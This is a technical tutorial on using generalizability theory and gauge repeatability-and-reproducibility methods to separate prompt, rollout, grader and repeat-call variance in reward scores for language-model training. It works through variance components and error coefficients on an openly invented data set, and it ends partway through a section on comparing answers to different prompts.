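# Generalizability theory and gauge repeatability and reproducibility for reward graders: separating prompt, rollout and grader variance

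## Why one reward score mixes several sources of variance

Generalizability theory is a statistical framework for estimating how much of the variation in a set of scores comes from the things scored and how much comes from the scoring procedure. Educational researchers developed it for tests and marked essays. Manufacturers use a similar method, the gauge repeatability and reproducibility study, to separate real differences between machined parts from differences in how people and instruments measure them. Both methods apply to reward scores, the numbers that reinforcement learning uses to train a language model. The model, called the policy, receives a prompt and samples several answers, called rollouts. A grader scores each rollout, and training makes the high-scoring rollouts more likely.

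Suppose the policy produces two rollouts for one prompt, A and B, and their scores are 7 and 6. Training will favour A. The gap of one point may exist because A is the better answer. It may also exist because a more lenient grader happened to score A, or because the grader's output varies from call to call and a second call on A would have given a 6. Two numbers cannot separate these explanations, but a fuller set of scores can. Here are invented scores from two graders that each score both rollouts twice:

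| | Grader 1, call 1 | Grader 1, call 2 | Grader 2, call 1 | Grader 2, call 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout A | 7 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Rollout B | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |

The first column favours A, but the average of all the scores favours B by 7.75 to 7.25. Grader 2 scores two points higher than Grader 1 on average, so comparing A's score from one grader with B's score from the other would mostly reflect the choice of grader. Grader 1's two scores for the same rollout differ by a point, while Grader 2's are identical. The gap between rollouts also depends on the grader, since Grader 1's average is the same for both and Grader 2's is a point higher for B. Eight scores are too few for reliable estimates, but the layout is right because every grader scores every rollout more than once.

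### Graders and calls

The meaning of "another grader" and "another call" depends on the kind of grader. A scalar reward model is a neural network, usually trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, that takes a prompt and a rollout and outputs a single number. For this kind of grader, another grader is another network trained with the same recipe but, for example, a different random seed or a different sample of human choices. Another call runs the same weights on the same text and gives the same number, apart from small numerical differences in the computation. Nearly all of the grader-draw variance, meaning the variance due to which grader and which call produced the score, therefore comes from the choice of network. A team that has trained only one network cannot measure this variance.

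A language-model judge is a general-purpose language model that reads the rollout and a grading instruction, often a rubric listing criteria and points, and writes a score. Because the judge samples its text, a second call can give the same rollout a different score. Another grader may be a different model or the same model with a reworded rubric, since a repeat call by definition keeps the grading instruction the same. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement for AI evaluation, supports this distinction by noting that a model's responses change with the format of the prompt even at temperature 0, which removes most sampling randomness. The chapter is discussing models under evaluation, but the point should also apply to judges because they are language models.

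A panel combines the scores of several graders, typically by averaging. The analysis treats each member as a separate grader, and calling the panel again means calling each member again. A team that stores only the average loses the record of how far the members disagreed. A panel that uses one model with three rubrics gives information about rubric wording but almost none about the choice of model.

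Repeat calls to the grader have to be independent. A cached reply is a copy of an earlier one, and a judge that can see its earlier score will tend to repeat it. Either mistake makes the grader's scores look more consistent than they are.

### The vocabulary

A variance component is the amount of variance that one source contributes to a single score. Suppose we averaged each prompt's scores over an endless supply of rollouts, graders and calls. Easy prompts would average higher than hard ones, and the variance of those averages is the prompt component. The grader component is likewise the variance of the graders' average scores, which differ because some graders are more lenient than others.

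Some variance components belong to combinations of factors. Robert Brennan, in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (1992), gives a hypothetical writing test in which people write essays on several topics and raters mark them. The component for topics is 0.06 and the component for raters is 0.02, so topics differ in difficulty more than raters differ in strictness. The person-by-topic component, which measures how much the ranking of the writers changes from one topic to the next, is 0.15. The person-by-rater component, which measures the same change between raters, is only 0.04. Brennan concludes that the test should use as many topics as practical and probably needs no more than two or three raters. For reward scores, the corresponding combinations are prompt-by-grader (a judge that is harsh on mathematics and generous on poetry) and rollout-by-grader (a judge that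 scores a particular answer higher than its general leniency would predict).

A facet is a source of variation in the measuring procedure. Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam (1965), in *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance*, use the example of measuring a person's weight. Nurse Thompson might take one reading at 11 in the morning on the machine in Dr. King's office. The facets are time, machine and observer, and the reading uses one condition from each. For reward scores, the main facets are graders and repeat calls.

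The object of measurement is whatever the score is used to distinguish. When training compares rollouts for the same prompt, the object is the rollout. When a team looks for prompts that are too easy to be worth training on, the object is the prompt. When the team compares two versions of the model, the object is the policy, and chance differences between the sampled rollouts count as noise, although differences between rollouts were the signal in the first case. Gleser and her co-authors made the same point with the example of an investigator who studies how weight changes from hour to hour and therefore cannot treat the time of day as noise.

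Each object has a universe score, the average it would get over every grader and call that the investigator would accept. Gleser and colleagues regard this score as the ideal basis for a decision, and an observed score as a sample from which to infer it. The investigator chooses which graders are acceptable. In Brennan's scenario, one investigator might accept only college instructors with a doctorate in English, while another might want high-school teachers. Likewise, a team that would accept any leading model as a judge with its rubric has a different universe from a team that can only run small models during training, and neither should use the other's variance components without checking.

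### Crossed, nested, random and fixed

Two factors are crossed when every level of one occurs with every level of the other. Graders and rollouts are crossed in the table above because both graders scored both rollouts. A factor is nested in another when each of its levels occurs within only one level of the other.

Rollouts are nested in prompts, so the third rollout for a geometry problem has only its number in common with the third rollout for a request to summarise a contract. Gleser and colleagues give the example of a study that asks each subject to rate his or her spouse, where "spouse" refers to a different person for every subject. The labels "rollout 1" and "rollout 3" can be swapped within a single prompt without losing information, whereas swapping two graders' labels within a single prompt would obscure which grader is lenient. An analysis that treats rollout number as a crossed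 factor will try to estimate an effect common to all third rollouts, which does not exist.

Nesting can also be a choice, as when one of Brennan's investigators saves effort by giving each essay topic its own set of raters. No calculation can then separate a rater's general strictness from that rater's strictness on the one topic. Nesting rollouts within prompts loses no such information, because an answer to one prompt can't also be an answer to all the others.

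Repeat grader calls normally behave like rollouts, in that the first call on rollout A has no special link to the first call on rollout B. But if a team makes all its first calls on one day and all its second calls a week later, and the provider updates the model in between, the day of scoring becomes a separate facet, crossed with the rollouts. Stanford AIMS Lab lists such version drift among the sources of inconsistency in AI evaluation.

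Whether a facet is random or fixed depends on how far the conclusion should reach. A facet is random when the conditions in the study represent a larger set and another study could just as well have used others. It is fixed when those particular conditions are the only ones of interest. In Brennan's example, the writing test has a reliability of 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 with three topics and two raters, both random. A second investigator uses the same variance components but treats the three topics as fixed, and the reliability rises to 0.88. It rises because the variance from writers who do well on some topics and badly on others now counts as signal instead of error, but the second investigator can conclude nothing about other topics.

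A team that cares only about one particular judge's average reward score may treat the grader as fixed. A team that picked the judge for convenience, and would have accepted several others, should treat the grader as random. Brennan points out that fixing every facet makes all error zero by definition, which he regards as nonsensical. A single scalar reward model comes close to this, because it gives the same response the same score on every call and so shows no visible error. That absence of error follows from how the team framed the question and is not evidence that the scores are good.

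### Two origins

Classical test theory, which dominated educational measurement for most of the twentieth century, treats an observed score as a true score plus a single random error. Its convenient reliability formulas include coefficient alpha, one of the best known, which Lee Cronbach published in 1951 and revisited in *My Current Thoughts on Coefficient Alpha and Successor Procedures* (Cronbach and Shavelson, 2004). But a single error term cannot separate the different errors that topics, raters and occasions introduce. By the early 1960s, several psychologists had noticed that the meaning of a "reliability coefficient" depended on how error was defined.

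In 1963 Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser recast reliability as a question about how well one can generalize from an observation to a universe of observations. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, call the 1963 paper the first article on the theory. In a 1965 paper, Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser extended the theory from one facet to several and separated the generalizability study, or G-study, which estimates the variance components, from the decision study, or D-study, which collects the scores used to make decisions. They and Nanda brought the work together in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972). According to Brennan and Liao (2020), in *Generalizability Theory References*, most researchers date the theory from that book, although one could trace its beginnings to the 1920s. Brennan, who did much to make the theory usable, describes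 the 1972 book as authoritative but generally too hard for a beginner, and he later wrote his own full treatment, *Generalizability Theory*.

His writing test shows the effect of separating the error terms. If the testers double the number of topics from three to six, the classical formula predicts that reliability will rise from 0.74 to 0.85. Keeping the sources of error separate gives a prediction of 0.82, because adding topics doesn't reduce raters' disagreement over particular writers, which the classical formula shrinks along with all other error. Similarly, extra calls to one judge average out the variation between calls but don't reduce the difference between that judge and other judges.

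Manufacturers developed a similar method separately. *Problems With the AIAG Gauge R&R Study* (Wheeler, 2021) traces the gauge study to work inside General Motors in the 1960s. In 1989 the company's method passed to the Automotive Industry Action Group, an association of car makers and suppliers, whose manual is in its fourth edition (AIAG, 2010). Wheeler thinks the original procedure had fundamental problems, but its design is sound and simple. As the software company JMP describes it in *About the Gauge R&R Method*, an engineer takes a random sample of parts from across the range that the process makes, and several operators measure each part several times. Repeatability is the variation when the same operator measures the same part again. Reproducibility is the variation between operators. The small table of scores for A and B has the same layout, with rollouts as the parts, graders as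 the operators and calls as the repeated measurements.

### A consistent grader can be wrong

Reliability is the consistency of a measurement, and validity is whether it measures what it is supposed to measure. In its chapter, Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but inaccurate. The lab adds that a thermometer with randomly fluctuating readings cannot be accurate in any useful sense. This is true of a single reading but too strong for an average. If the fluctuations are centred on the right temperature, averaging enough readings will recover it, but averaging will not remove a constant two-degree error.

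A bias shared by every grader can make reward scores look more reliable than they are if it affects some rollouts more than others. Adding two points to every rollout doesn't change the differences between them, but if every grader adds a point for length, long rollouts score higher on every call, and the analysis counts that difference as real variance between rollouts. The estimated rollout component and reliability are then higher than they would be for graders without the bias. A bias in just one grader is easier to catch because it appears as disagreement with the others. To detect a shared bias, a team needs evidence from outside the set of graders, such as answers whose correctness it already knows. Studies of language-model judges have found some that are consistent but wrong.

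### The running example

All the calculations use one invented data set. A team samples 4 rollouts for each of 50 prompts. Three graders each score every rollout twice, in independent calls, for 1,200 scores in all. Graders are crossed with prompts and rollouts, and rollouts are nested in prompts. The team treats its three graders as a sample from the many it could have used.

Six sources contribute to the variance of a score in this design. Prompts differ most, because some are much easier than others. Rollouts for the same prompt differ less, and training is supposed to act on these differences. Differences in the graders' general leniency and variation between repeat calls are smaller still, and similar in size to each other. The two smallest sources are the graders' leniency towards particular prompts and towards particular rollouts. A linear model gives each source its own term in the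 score, and because the terms are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the variance of a single score.

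## From scores to variance components: the mean-square calculation

Every score in the running example carries four labels: its prompt, its rollout, its grader and its call. The linear model writes the score as an overall mean plus six effects:

X(prgk) = μ + ν(p) + ν(r:p) + ν(g) + ν(pg) + ν(rg:p) + ν(e)

Here X(prgk) is the score from call k to grader g on rollout r of prompt p, and μ is the average over every prompt, rollout, grader and call that the team would accept. Each ν (nu) is a deviation from what the simpler terms predict. A grader that averages half a point above μ has ν(g) = 0.5. If that grader scores a geometry prompt only 0.1 points above the average grader, its ν(pg) for that prompt is −0.4. ν(rg:p) is the corresponding deviation for a single rollout, and ν(e) is the difference between one call and the average of infinitely many calls to the same grader on the same rollout.

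Four fully crossed factors would give 15 effects, one for every combination of factors. Nesting reduces them to six. Rollout 3 of one prompt has no connection to rollout 3 of another, so the rollout effect and the prompt-by-rollout interaction merge into ν(r:p). The two interactions between rollouts and graders merge into ν(rg:p) for the same reason. The eight effects that include the call merge into ν(e). Apart from the repeat calls, this is a standard design. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a set of training slides from the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), illustrates it with a team of raters who scored each teacher on a different set of tasks. The teachers correspond to prompts and the tasks to rollouts.

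### What the model assumes

Each effect has an average of zero. This does not restrict the model, because any other average could be moved into μ. The effects are also uncorrelated with one another. Brennan (2006), in *Unbiased Estimates of Variance Components with Bootstrap Procedures*, explains that the zero correlation follows from the theory's definitions when effects have no label in common, such as ν(p) and ν(g), but that people usually assume it when effects share a label, such as ν(p) and ν(pg).

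Many texts make the stronger assumption that the effects are independent, which reward scores can easily violate. On a scale that stops at 10, for example, graders have little room to disagree about an easy prompt on which nearly every rollout deserves a 9 or 10. The calculation still works, but σ²(pg) is an average over prompts where graders disagree a lot and prompts where they hardly disagree. Similarly, if a judge is consistent on clear cases and inconsistent on borderline ones, σ²(e) is an average over both.

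Adding effects also assumes that the step from 3 to 4 is the same size as the step from 8 to 9. Stanford AIMS Lab considers this assumption usually defensible for rating scales with at least five roughly evenly spaced categories. Pass/fail rewards need separate treatment.

Graders must be independent of one another, just as repeat calls must be. Verhelst (2004), in *Generalizability Theory*, a supplement to a Council of Europe manual on language examinations, warns that raters who decide jointly make the results "misleading and useless". A panel of judges that read one another's scores before answering has the same defect. For studies that vary the wording of prompts to a language model, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) also requires all the variants to measure the same thing, with the same task or rubric, answer format,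 reasoning level and scoring mode. By that standard, a judge with a politeness rubric cannot join a set that grades correctness.

Finally, the design is balanced, meaning that no scores are missing and every prompt has the same number of rollouts. It has np prompts (50 in the running example), nr rollouts per prompt (4), ng graders (3) and nk calls (2).

### Sums of squares

The effects are unknown, but averages of the scores give estimates of them. The eight scores for rollouts A and B are enough to show how. Averaged over the two calls, they are:

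| | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout A | 6.5 | 8.0 | 7.25 |
| Rollout B | 6.5 | 9.0 | 7.75 |
| Average | 6.5 | 8.5 | 7.50 |

Grader 2 gave rollout B a 9 on both calls, so its average for B is 9 and the repeat-call deviation is zero. B's average is 0.25 above the overall average of 7.5, and Grader 2's average is 1 above it. Adding both differences to 7.5 gives a predicted score of 8.75, so the rollout-by-grader deviation is 9 − 8.75 = 0.25.

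We split all eight scores this way, then square the deviations and add up each kind separately. The sums of squares are 0.5 for rollouts, 8 for graders, 0.5 for the rollout-by-grader interaction and 1 for repeat calls. They total 10. Because the design is balanced, this exactly equals the sum of the squared differences between the eight scores and their mean of 7.5.

With many prompts there are six kinds of deviation. The overall average is m, the average of all scores on a prompt is m(p), the average of all scores on one rollout is m(pr), and so on. Each sum of squares is one kind of deviation, squared and summed over all 1,200 scores.

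| Effect | Deviation | Degrees of freedom | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | m(p) − m | np − 1 | 49 |
| r:p | m(pr) − m(p) | np(nr − 1) | 150 |
| g | m(g) − m | ng − 1 | 2 |
| pg | m(pg) − m(p) − m(g) + m | (np − 1)(ng − 1) | 98 |
| rg:p | m(prg) − m(pr) − m(pg) + m(p) | np(nr − 1)(ng − 1) | 300 |
| e | X − m(prg) | np·nr·ng(nk − 1) | 600 |

The degrees of freedom are the number of deviations that can vary freely. The 50 prompt deviations must add up to zero, so any 49 of them determine the last. The four rollout deviations within each prompt must also add up to zero, so three are free per prompt, or 150 across the 50 prompts. The six degrees-of-freedom values add up to 1,199, one less than the number of scores.

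A mean square (MS) is a sum of squares (SS) divided by its degrees of freedom. In the running example, the mean squares are 28.00 for prompts (SS = 1,372), 2.80 for rollouts (SS = 420), 101.60 for graders (SS = 203.2), 1.60 for prompt-by-grader (SS = 156.8), 0.40 for rollout-by-grader (SS = 120) and 0.20 for repeat calls (SS = 120).

These numbers still have to be converted into variance components. Graders contribute less variance than prompts or rollouts, but their mean square is by far the largest because each grader's average is taken over 400 scores, and the sum of squares counts its squared deviation 400 times. Shares of the total sum of squares can also mislead, since prompts account for 57 percent of that total but only 48 percent of the variance of a score, as the full calculation will show.

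### What a mean square estimates

The expected mean square, written EMS, is the value that a mean square would average over endless repetitions of the study with new prompts, rollouts, graders and calls. For rollouts, the derivation starts from the deviation m(pr) − m(p). Averaging the model over the graders and calls gives

m(pr) = μ + ν(p) + ν(r:p) + average ν(g) + average ν(pg) + average ν(rg:p) + average ν(e)

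The prompt's average, m(p), is the average of four such expressions. The terms μ and ν(p) are the same in all four. So are the averages of ν(g) and ν(pg), because the same three graders scored every rollout. Subtracting m(p) removes these four terms and leaves the parts that vary from rollout to rollout, which are the rollout's own effect, the average of its three rollout-by-grader effects, and the average of its six repeat-call effects.

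The average of n uncorrelated effects with variance σ² has variance σ²/n. Brennan shows why by squaring the sum of the effects. The expansion contains n squares, each with expected value σ², and n(n − 1) products of different effects, each with expected value zero. If the same condition appears twice in the sample, as when a panel includes one model under two names, the product of the two copies has expected value σ² instead, and the average has variance greater than σ²/n.

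The rollout averages for one prompt therefore vary around their common centre with variance

σ²(r:p) + σ²(rg:p)/ng + σ²(e)/(ng·nk) = 0.40 + 0.10/3 + 0.20/6 = 0.467

The usual sample variance of the four averages, with a divisor of 3, estimates this quantity without bias, and so does its average over 50 prompts. The sum of squares counts each rollout's deviation once for each of its ng·nk = 6 scores, so the mean square is six times as large:

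EMS(r:p) = σ²(e) + nk σ²(rg:p) + nk·ng σ²(r:p) = 0.20 + 0.20 + 2.40 = 2.80

The other five lines follow from the same argument, but a general rule gives them faster. Cornfield and Tukey (1956), in *Average Values of Mean Squares in Factorials*, proved it for designs with any number of factors. Utah State University's *STAT 5200 Handout #15b* presents the rule as a table with a row for each effect and a column for each label. A cell holds 1 if the effect contains the label, and otherwise the number of levels that label has. The product of the cells in a row is the multiplier for that effect's variance component.

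| Effect | p (50) | r (4) | g (3) | k (2) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 24 |
| r:p | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| g | 50 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 400 |
| pg | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| rg:p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| e | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The multiplier is simply the number of scores that share one value of the effect. One grader's leniency, for example, affects 400 scores. When all factors are random, the expected mean square for an effect is the sum of multiplier times component over that effect and every other effect that contains all of its labels. The grader line thus includes g, pg, rg:p and e, but not p or r:p, which have no grader label. In symbols, the six lines are:

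| Mean square | Expected value |
|---|---|
| MS(e) | σ²(e) |
| MS(rg:p) | σ²(e) + nk σ²(rg:p) |
| MS(pg) | σ²(e) + nk σ²(rg:p) + nk·nr σ²(pg) |
| MS(g) | σ²(e) + nk σ²(rg:p) + nk·nr σ²(pg) + nk·nr·np σ²(g) |
| MS(r:p) | σ²(e) + nk σ²(rg:p) + nk·ng σ²(r:p) |
| MS(p) | σ²(e) + nk σ²(rg:p) + nk·nr σ²(pg) + nk·ng σ²(r:p) + nk·ng·nr σ²(p) |

The rollout component is absent from the prompt-by-grader line because every grader scored the same four rollouts. Verhelst illustrates this with a music contest. If each student plays a piece once for the whole jury, an unlucky performance lowers every juror's score without making the jurors disagree. But if the student played it again for each juror, chance differences between the performances would look like disagreement between jurors. Likewise, sampling fresh rollouts for each grader would mix the policy's variation into the estimate of how much the graders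 differ.

### Solving for the components

Going down the table, each line adds exactly one new component, so the equations are triangular and can be solved one at a time by subtraction. Stanford AIMS Lab's chapter classes this as a method of moments, which sets observed summary statistics equal to the values the model predicts. The method does not assume that scores follow a bell curve. Of the three approaches in the chapter, Stanford AIMS Lab says this one needs the least computation but is also the crudest, because it uses so little of the data.

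| Component | Calculation | Result | Share of total | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ²(e) | MS(e) | 0.20 | 9.5% | 0.45 |
| σ²(rg:p) | (0.40 − 0.20) / 2 | 0.10 | 4.8% | 0.32 |
| σ²(pg) | (1.60 − 0.40) / 8 | 0.15 | 7.1% | 0.39 |
| σ²(g) | (101.60 − 1.60) / 400 | 0.25 | 11.9% | 0.50 |
| σ²(r:p) | (2.80 − 0.40) / 6 | 0.40 | 19.0% | 0.63 |
| σ²(p) | (28.00 − 2.80 − 1.60 + 0.40) / 24 | 1.00 | 47.6% | 1.00 |

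Only the last calculation uses more than two mean squares. In general form it is

σ²(p) = (MS(p) − MS(r:p) − MS(pg) + MS(rg:p)) / (nk·ng·nr)

The prompt mean square, MS(p), includes rollout and prompt-by-grader variance, so we subtract MS(r:p) and MS(pg) to isolate the prompt variance. Each of these also contains σ²(e) + nk σ²(rg:p), which MS(p) contains only once. Subtracting both therefore removes it twice, so we add MS(rg:p) to put it back once. The formula for persons in Brennan's writing test likewise subtracts two interaction mean squares and adds back the highest-order one.

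The calculation recovers the true variance components exactly because the invented mean squares equal their expected values. Real mean squares vary around their expected values, so the difference between two of them can be negative when the true component is small. The estimates are still unbiased because they are sums and differences of unbiased quantities.

The same procedure works for much larger designs. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) crosses five factors, including persons, models and prompt templates, which gives 31 effects. Its calculation starts with the highest-order interaction and works down, keeping any negative estimates while solving for the remaining components and setting them to zero only when reporting. The study had one observation per cell, so it could not separate the highest-order interaction from residual error.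 In the running example, the second call makes it possible to separate σ²(rg:p) from σ²(e).

For rollouts A and B, repeat calls have four degrees of freedom, so their mean square is 1/4 = 0.25. The other three mean squares equal their sums of squares. The rollout-by-grader component is (0.5 − 0.25)/2 = 0.125, and the rollout component is (0.5 − 0.5)/4 = 0. B's average was half a point higher than A's, but the graders' disagreement and the variation between calls would typically produce a gap of that size between two equally good answers. These eight scores therefore give no reason to prefer B, although they cannot prove that A and B are equal.

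### When the model leaves out a term

A model with fewer terms is easier to fit, but the variance from the omitted terms becomes part of the terms that remain. *CyclicJudge* (2026), a paper on reducing judge bias in language-model evaluation, estimates variance components for scenarios, generations and judges, which correspond to prompts, rollouts and graders. Its model has no separate interaction terms, so its residual combines the graders' disagreement about prompts, their disagreement about rollouts and random noise.

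Suppose a team applied those estimators to the running example with a single call per rollout and grader. The expected mean squares would be 14.10 for prompts, 1.50 for rollouts, 0.90 for prompt-by-grader and 0.30 for rollout-by-grader. Pooling the last two, weighted by their degrees of freedom, gives a residual of 0.45. The rollout component would then be (1.50 − 0.45)/3 = 0.35 instead of 0.40, and the prompt component would be (14.10 − 1.50)/12 = 1.05 instead of 1.00. These errors are small because σ²(pg) is small. If graders disagreed strongly about which prompts deserve high scores, the shorter model's estimate could leave out most of the real variation between rollouts.

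*CyclicJudge* also divides the squared judge deviations by the number of judges rather than by one less than that number, which measures the spread of only the judges in the study. In the running example, with three graders, this would reduce the 0.25 to about 0.17. The smaller figure is appropriate if a team will only ever use those three graders, but too low if it regards them as a sample.

Software can cause a similar discrepancy when a team treats graders as fixed. The classical version of the Cornfield–Tukey rule assumes that interactions between a fixed and a random factor sum to zero over the fixed levels. A statistics help page from UCLA (2007) notes that several well-known textbooks use this convention but that most programs for mixed models, including those in SAS and Stata, do not. Under the convention, the expected mean square for prompts no longer contains σ²(pg), so the prompt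 component is (28.00 − 2.80)/24 = 1.05 and the rollout component is (2.80 − 0.20)/6 = 0.43. Without it, they remain 1.00 and 0.40. Both pairs are correct, but the larger values describe how far prompts and rollouts differ on the average of these three graders, and the smaller values on the average of all acceptable graders. A team that compares components from two studies should first check which convention each one used.

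### Why the variance of prompt averages is too large

A simpler way to measure how much prompts differ would be to average the 24 scores for each prompt and take the variance of the 50 averages. This gives too large a number. Each average contains the prompt's own effect together with leftovers from the particular rollouts, graders and calls behind it:

Variance of prompt averages = σ²(p) + σ²(r:p)/nr + σ²(pg)/ng + σ²(rg:p)/(nr·ng) + σ²(e)/(nr·ng·nk)

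In the running example this is 1.00 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.008 + 0.008 = 1.17, which equals the prompt mean square divided by 24. The grader component σ²(g) is absent because the same graders scored every prompt and so shifted all the averages equally. Stanford AIMS Lab describes the same bias in estimates of model ability, where noisy estimates vary more than the true abilities do. Subtracting the average squared standard error corrects that bias, as subtracting the other mean squares does here.

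Averaging over 24 scores keeps the excess modest, but reinforcement learning often has fewer. With four rollouts per prompt, one grader and one call, the variance of the prompt averages would be 1.00 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.025 + 0.05 = 1.325, almost a third too high. More calls would reduce only the last term. More rollouts would reduce every excess term except the 0.15, which comes from the single grader's leniency towards particular prompts.

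The excess matters most when the real differences are small. *Some Measurement Characteristics of Aggregated Versus Individual Scores* (Brennan, 1993) reports variance components from course evaluations in a physics department, where students in 15 classes rated their instructors on eight items. Students within classes correspond to rollouts within prompts, and items correspond to graders. The component for classes was only 0.03, compared with 0.17 for students within a class, 0.05 for the class-by-item interaction and 0.28 for the student-by-item interaction combined with error. With 20 students per class, the class averages would have a variance of 0.0465, which is 55% more than the class component.

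More data shrink the excess, but slowly when the groups are alike. Brennan also reports a state administration of the ACT mathematics test, with 60 items and about 145 students per school. His variance components imply that the variance of the school averages is still about 16 percent above the true variance between schools. A team that ranks prompts by average reward to find the easiest and hardest faces the same problem, because some prompts at both extremes will be there by luck.

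### What the components mean in practice

Each component is in squared points, so its square root is easier to interpret. The square root of the grader component, 0.25, is 0.5, so a grader one standard deviation more lenient than average adds half a point to every score it gives. The four grader and call components, σ²(g), σ²(pg), σ²(rg:p) and σ²(e), add up to 0.70, so a third of the variance of a single score in the running example depends on which grader and which call produced it.

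The prompt component σ²(p) depends on the set of prompts as much as on the policy. A set that mixes arithmetic with research mathematics will have a larger σ²(p) than a set of school algebra problems, even if the policy and graders are the same.

The rollout component σ²(r:p) would probably fall if the team sampled the policy at a lower temperature, because the answers would be more alike. It can therefore change during training even if the graders do not, and a G-study of an early policy may be out of date for a later one.

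The prompt-by-grader component σ²(pg) is large when graders are harsh on different prompts. One judge might deduct points whenever a medical question receives a direct answer, while another does so for fiction that includes violence. The first judge's scores then drop for every rollout on the medical prompt. A team can find such cases by listing the largest values of m(pg) − m(p) − m(g) + m and reading the corresponding prompts. A large σ²(pg) often means that the grading instruction is ambiguous for some type of prompt, which is easier to fix than a general difference in taste.

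The rollout-by-grader component σ²(rg:p) reflects graders' disagreement about particular rollouts for the same prompt. If one grader rewards a proof that skips routine steps and another penalises it, their scores differ for that rollout but may match on the other three.

Only the repeat-call component, σ²(e), concerns a grader's agreement with itself, so a value of zero gives no information about the other components. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a pilot with 20 responses in which a judge gave identical scores on two runs. The test–retest coefficient was therefore 1.000, and would have been however good or bad the judge was. The paper's main design crosses 210 responses with three paraphrases of the grading instruction, which count as three graders in the terms used here. In a simulated case where the judge never varies for a given wording,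 that design estimates the residual as zero but still recovers a wording component of 0.177, which repeated calls alone would have missed.

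## Relative and absolute error for different decisions

The six variance components describe a single score from one call to one grader, but most decisions depend on the difference between two scores or the average of several. A D-study uses the components from the G-study to predict the error in the scores a team plans to use. As in the mean-square derivation, averaging over ng graders with nk calls each divides σ²(g) by ng and σ²(e) by ng·nk. Here ng and nk are the planned numbers, so a team can run its G-study with three graders and then calculate the error for one grader or ten.

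Dividing gives the size of each variance term. Which terms count as error depends on what the team is comparing and on whether it uses only the differences between scores or also relies on the value of each score.

### Two rollouts for one prompt

Suppose the same graders score rollouts A and B for one prompt, with the same number of calls each, and we average each rollout's scores. Writing ν(A) for rollout A's own effect and ν(Ag) for a grader's particular leniency towards it, A's average is

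X(A) = μ + ν(p) + ν(A) + average ν(g) + average ν(pg) + average ν(Ag) + average ν(e)

B's average has the same form. Subtracting it from A's leaves

X(A) − X(B) = [ν(A) − ν(B)] + [average ν(Ag) − average ν(Bg)] + [difference of the average call effects]

Both rollouts share a prompt and a set of graders, so μ, ν(p) and the averages of ν(g) and ν(pg) cancel, as they did in the rollout mean square. *CyclicJudge* relies on the same cancellation. When the same judges score every generation in a scenario, judge bias drops out of the comparison between generations.

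The first bracket is the difference between the two universe scores, and its variance is 2σ²(r:p). The other two brackets are error. Their variance also has a factor of 2, which we can drop from both sides to get

Universe-score variance = σ²(r:p)

Relative error variance = σ²(rg:p)/ng + σ²(e)/(ng·nk)

The generalizability coefficient Eρ² is the universe-score variance divided by the sum of the universe-score variance and the relative error variance. In the running example, with one grader and one call, it is 0.40/(0.40 + 0.10 + 0.20) = 0.57, so differences in universe score account for 57 percent of the variance in score gaps between rollouts for the same prompt.

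We can convert a coefficient of 0.57 into the share of answer pairs that the scores put in the right order. If the effects are normally distributed, that share is 1/2 + arcsin(√Eρ²)/π, or 77 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In the other 23 percent, the answer with the lower universe score gets the higher reward.

Absolute error is the difference between a rollout's observed score and its universe score. A's universe score is μ + ν(p) + ν(A), and there is no second score to cancel the grader terms, so all of them remain:

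Absolute error variance = [σ²(g) + σ²(pg) + σ²(rg:p)]/ng + σ²(e)/(ng·nk)

With one grader and one call, the absolute error variance is 0.70 and the relative error variance is 0.30. The dependability coefficient Φ uses absolute instead of relative error in the denominator, so it equals 0.40/1.10 = 0.36. Stanford AIMS Lab describes a judge that awards 4s and 5s where another awards 2s and 3s, although both rank the models identically. This difference in scoring level lowers Φ but leaves the generalizability coefficient Eρ² unchanged.

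Eρ² is sufficient for training that compares rollouts within a prompt, provided the same graders score all of them. If a system sends each rollout to a randomly chosen grader, the grader terms no longer cancel, and Φ is the appropriate coefficient. In the running example, the share of correctly ordered pairs would fall from 77 to 71 percent.

Larger designs reduce the error, but by amounts that depend on what the team adds:

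| Scores per rollout | Relative error variance | Eρ² | Pairs in the right order | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grader, 1 call | 0.30 | 0.57 | 77% | 0.36 |
| 1 grader, 4 calls | 0.15 | 0.73 | 83% | 0.42 |
| 1 grader, unlimited calls | 0.10 | 0.80 | 85% | 0.44 |
| 4 graders, 1 call each | 0.075 | 0.84 | 87% | 0.70 |

Because repeat calls shrink only σ²(e), Eρ² with one grader cannot exceed 0.40/0.50 = 0.80. Calling four graders once each takes as many calls as calling one grader four times, and it gives a higher Eρ² than one grader with unlimited calls. The advantage is larger for Φ, because extra graders also average out general leniency and leniency towards the prompt.

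The same calculation can also find a design that meets a target coefficient. Stanford AIMS Lab gives 0.90 as an example target. For a coefficient of 0.90 within a prompt, the relative error variance must fall to 0.044. Seven graders with one call each would achieve this. Three graders would need six calls each, or 18 in all, and two graders could not reach the target with any number of calls.

### Responses to different prompts

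A team that wants to fine-tune on the best few hundred responses in a batch has to compare answers to different prompts. Subtracting the scores that the same graders gave two such answers cancels only μ and the average of ν(g). The prompt effects remain and are part of what the team is comparing. The prompt-by-grader effects also remain, but as error, because a grader that is harsh on geometry lowers the score of a geometry answer but not of an answer on another topic.

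Universe-score variance = σ²(p) + σ²(r:p)

Relative error variance = [σ²(pg) + σ²(rg:p)]/ng + σ²(e)/(ng·nk)

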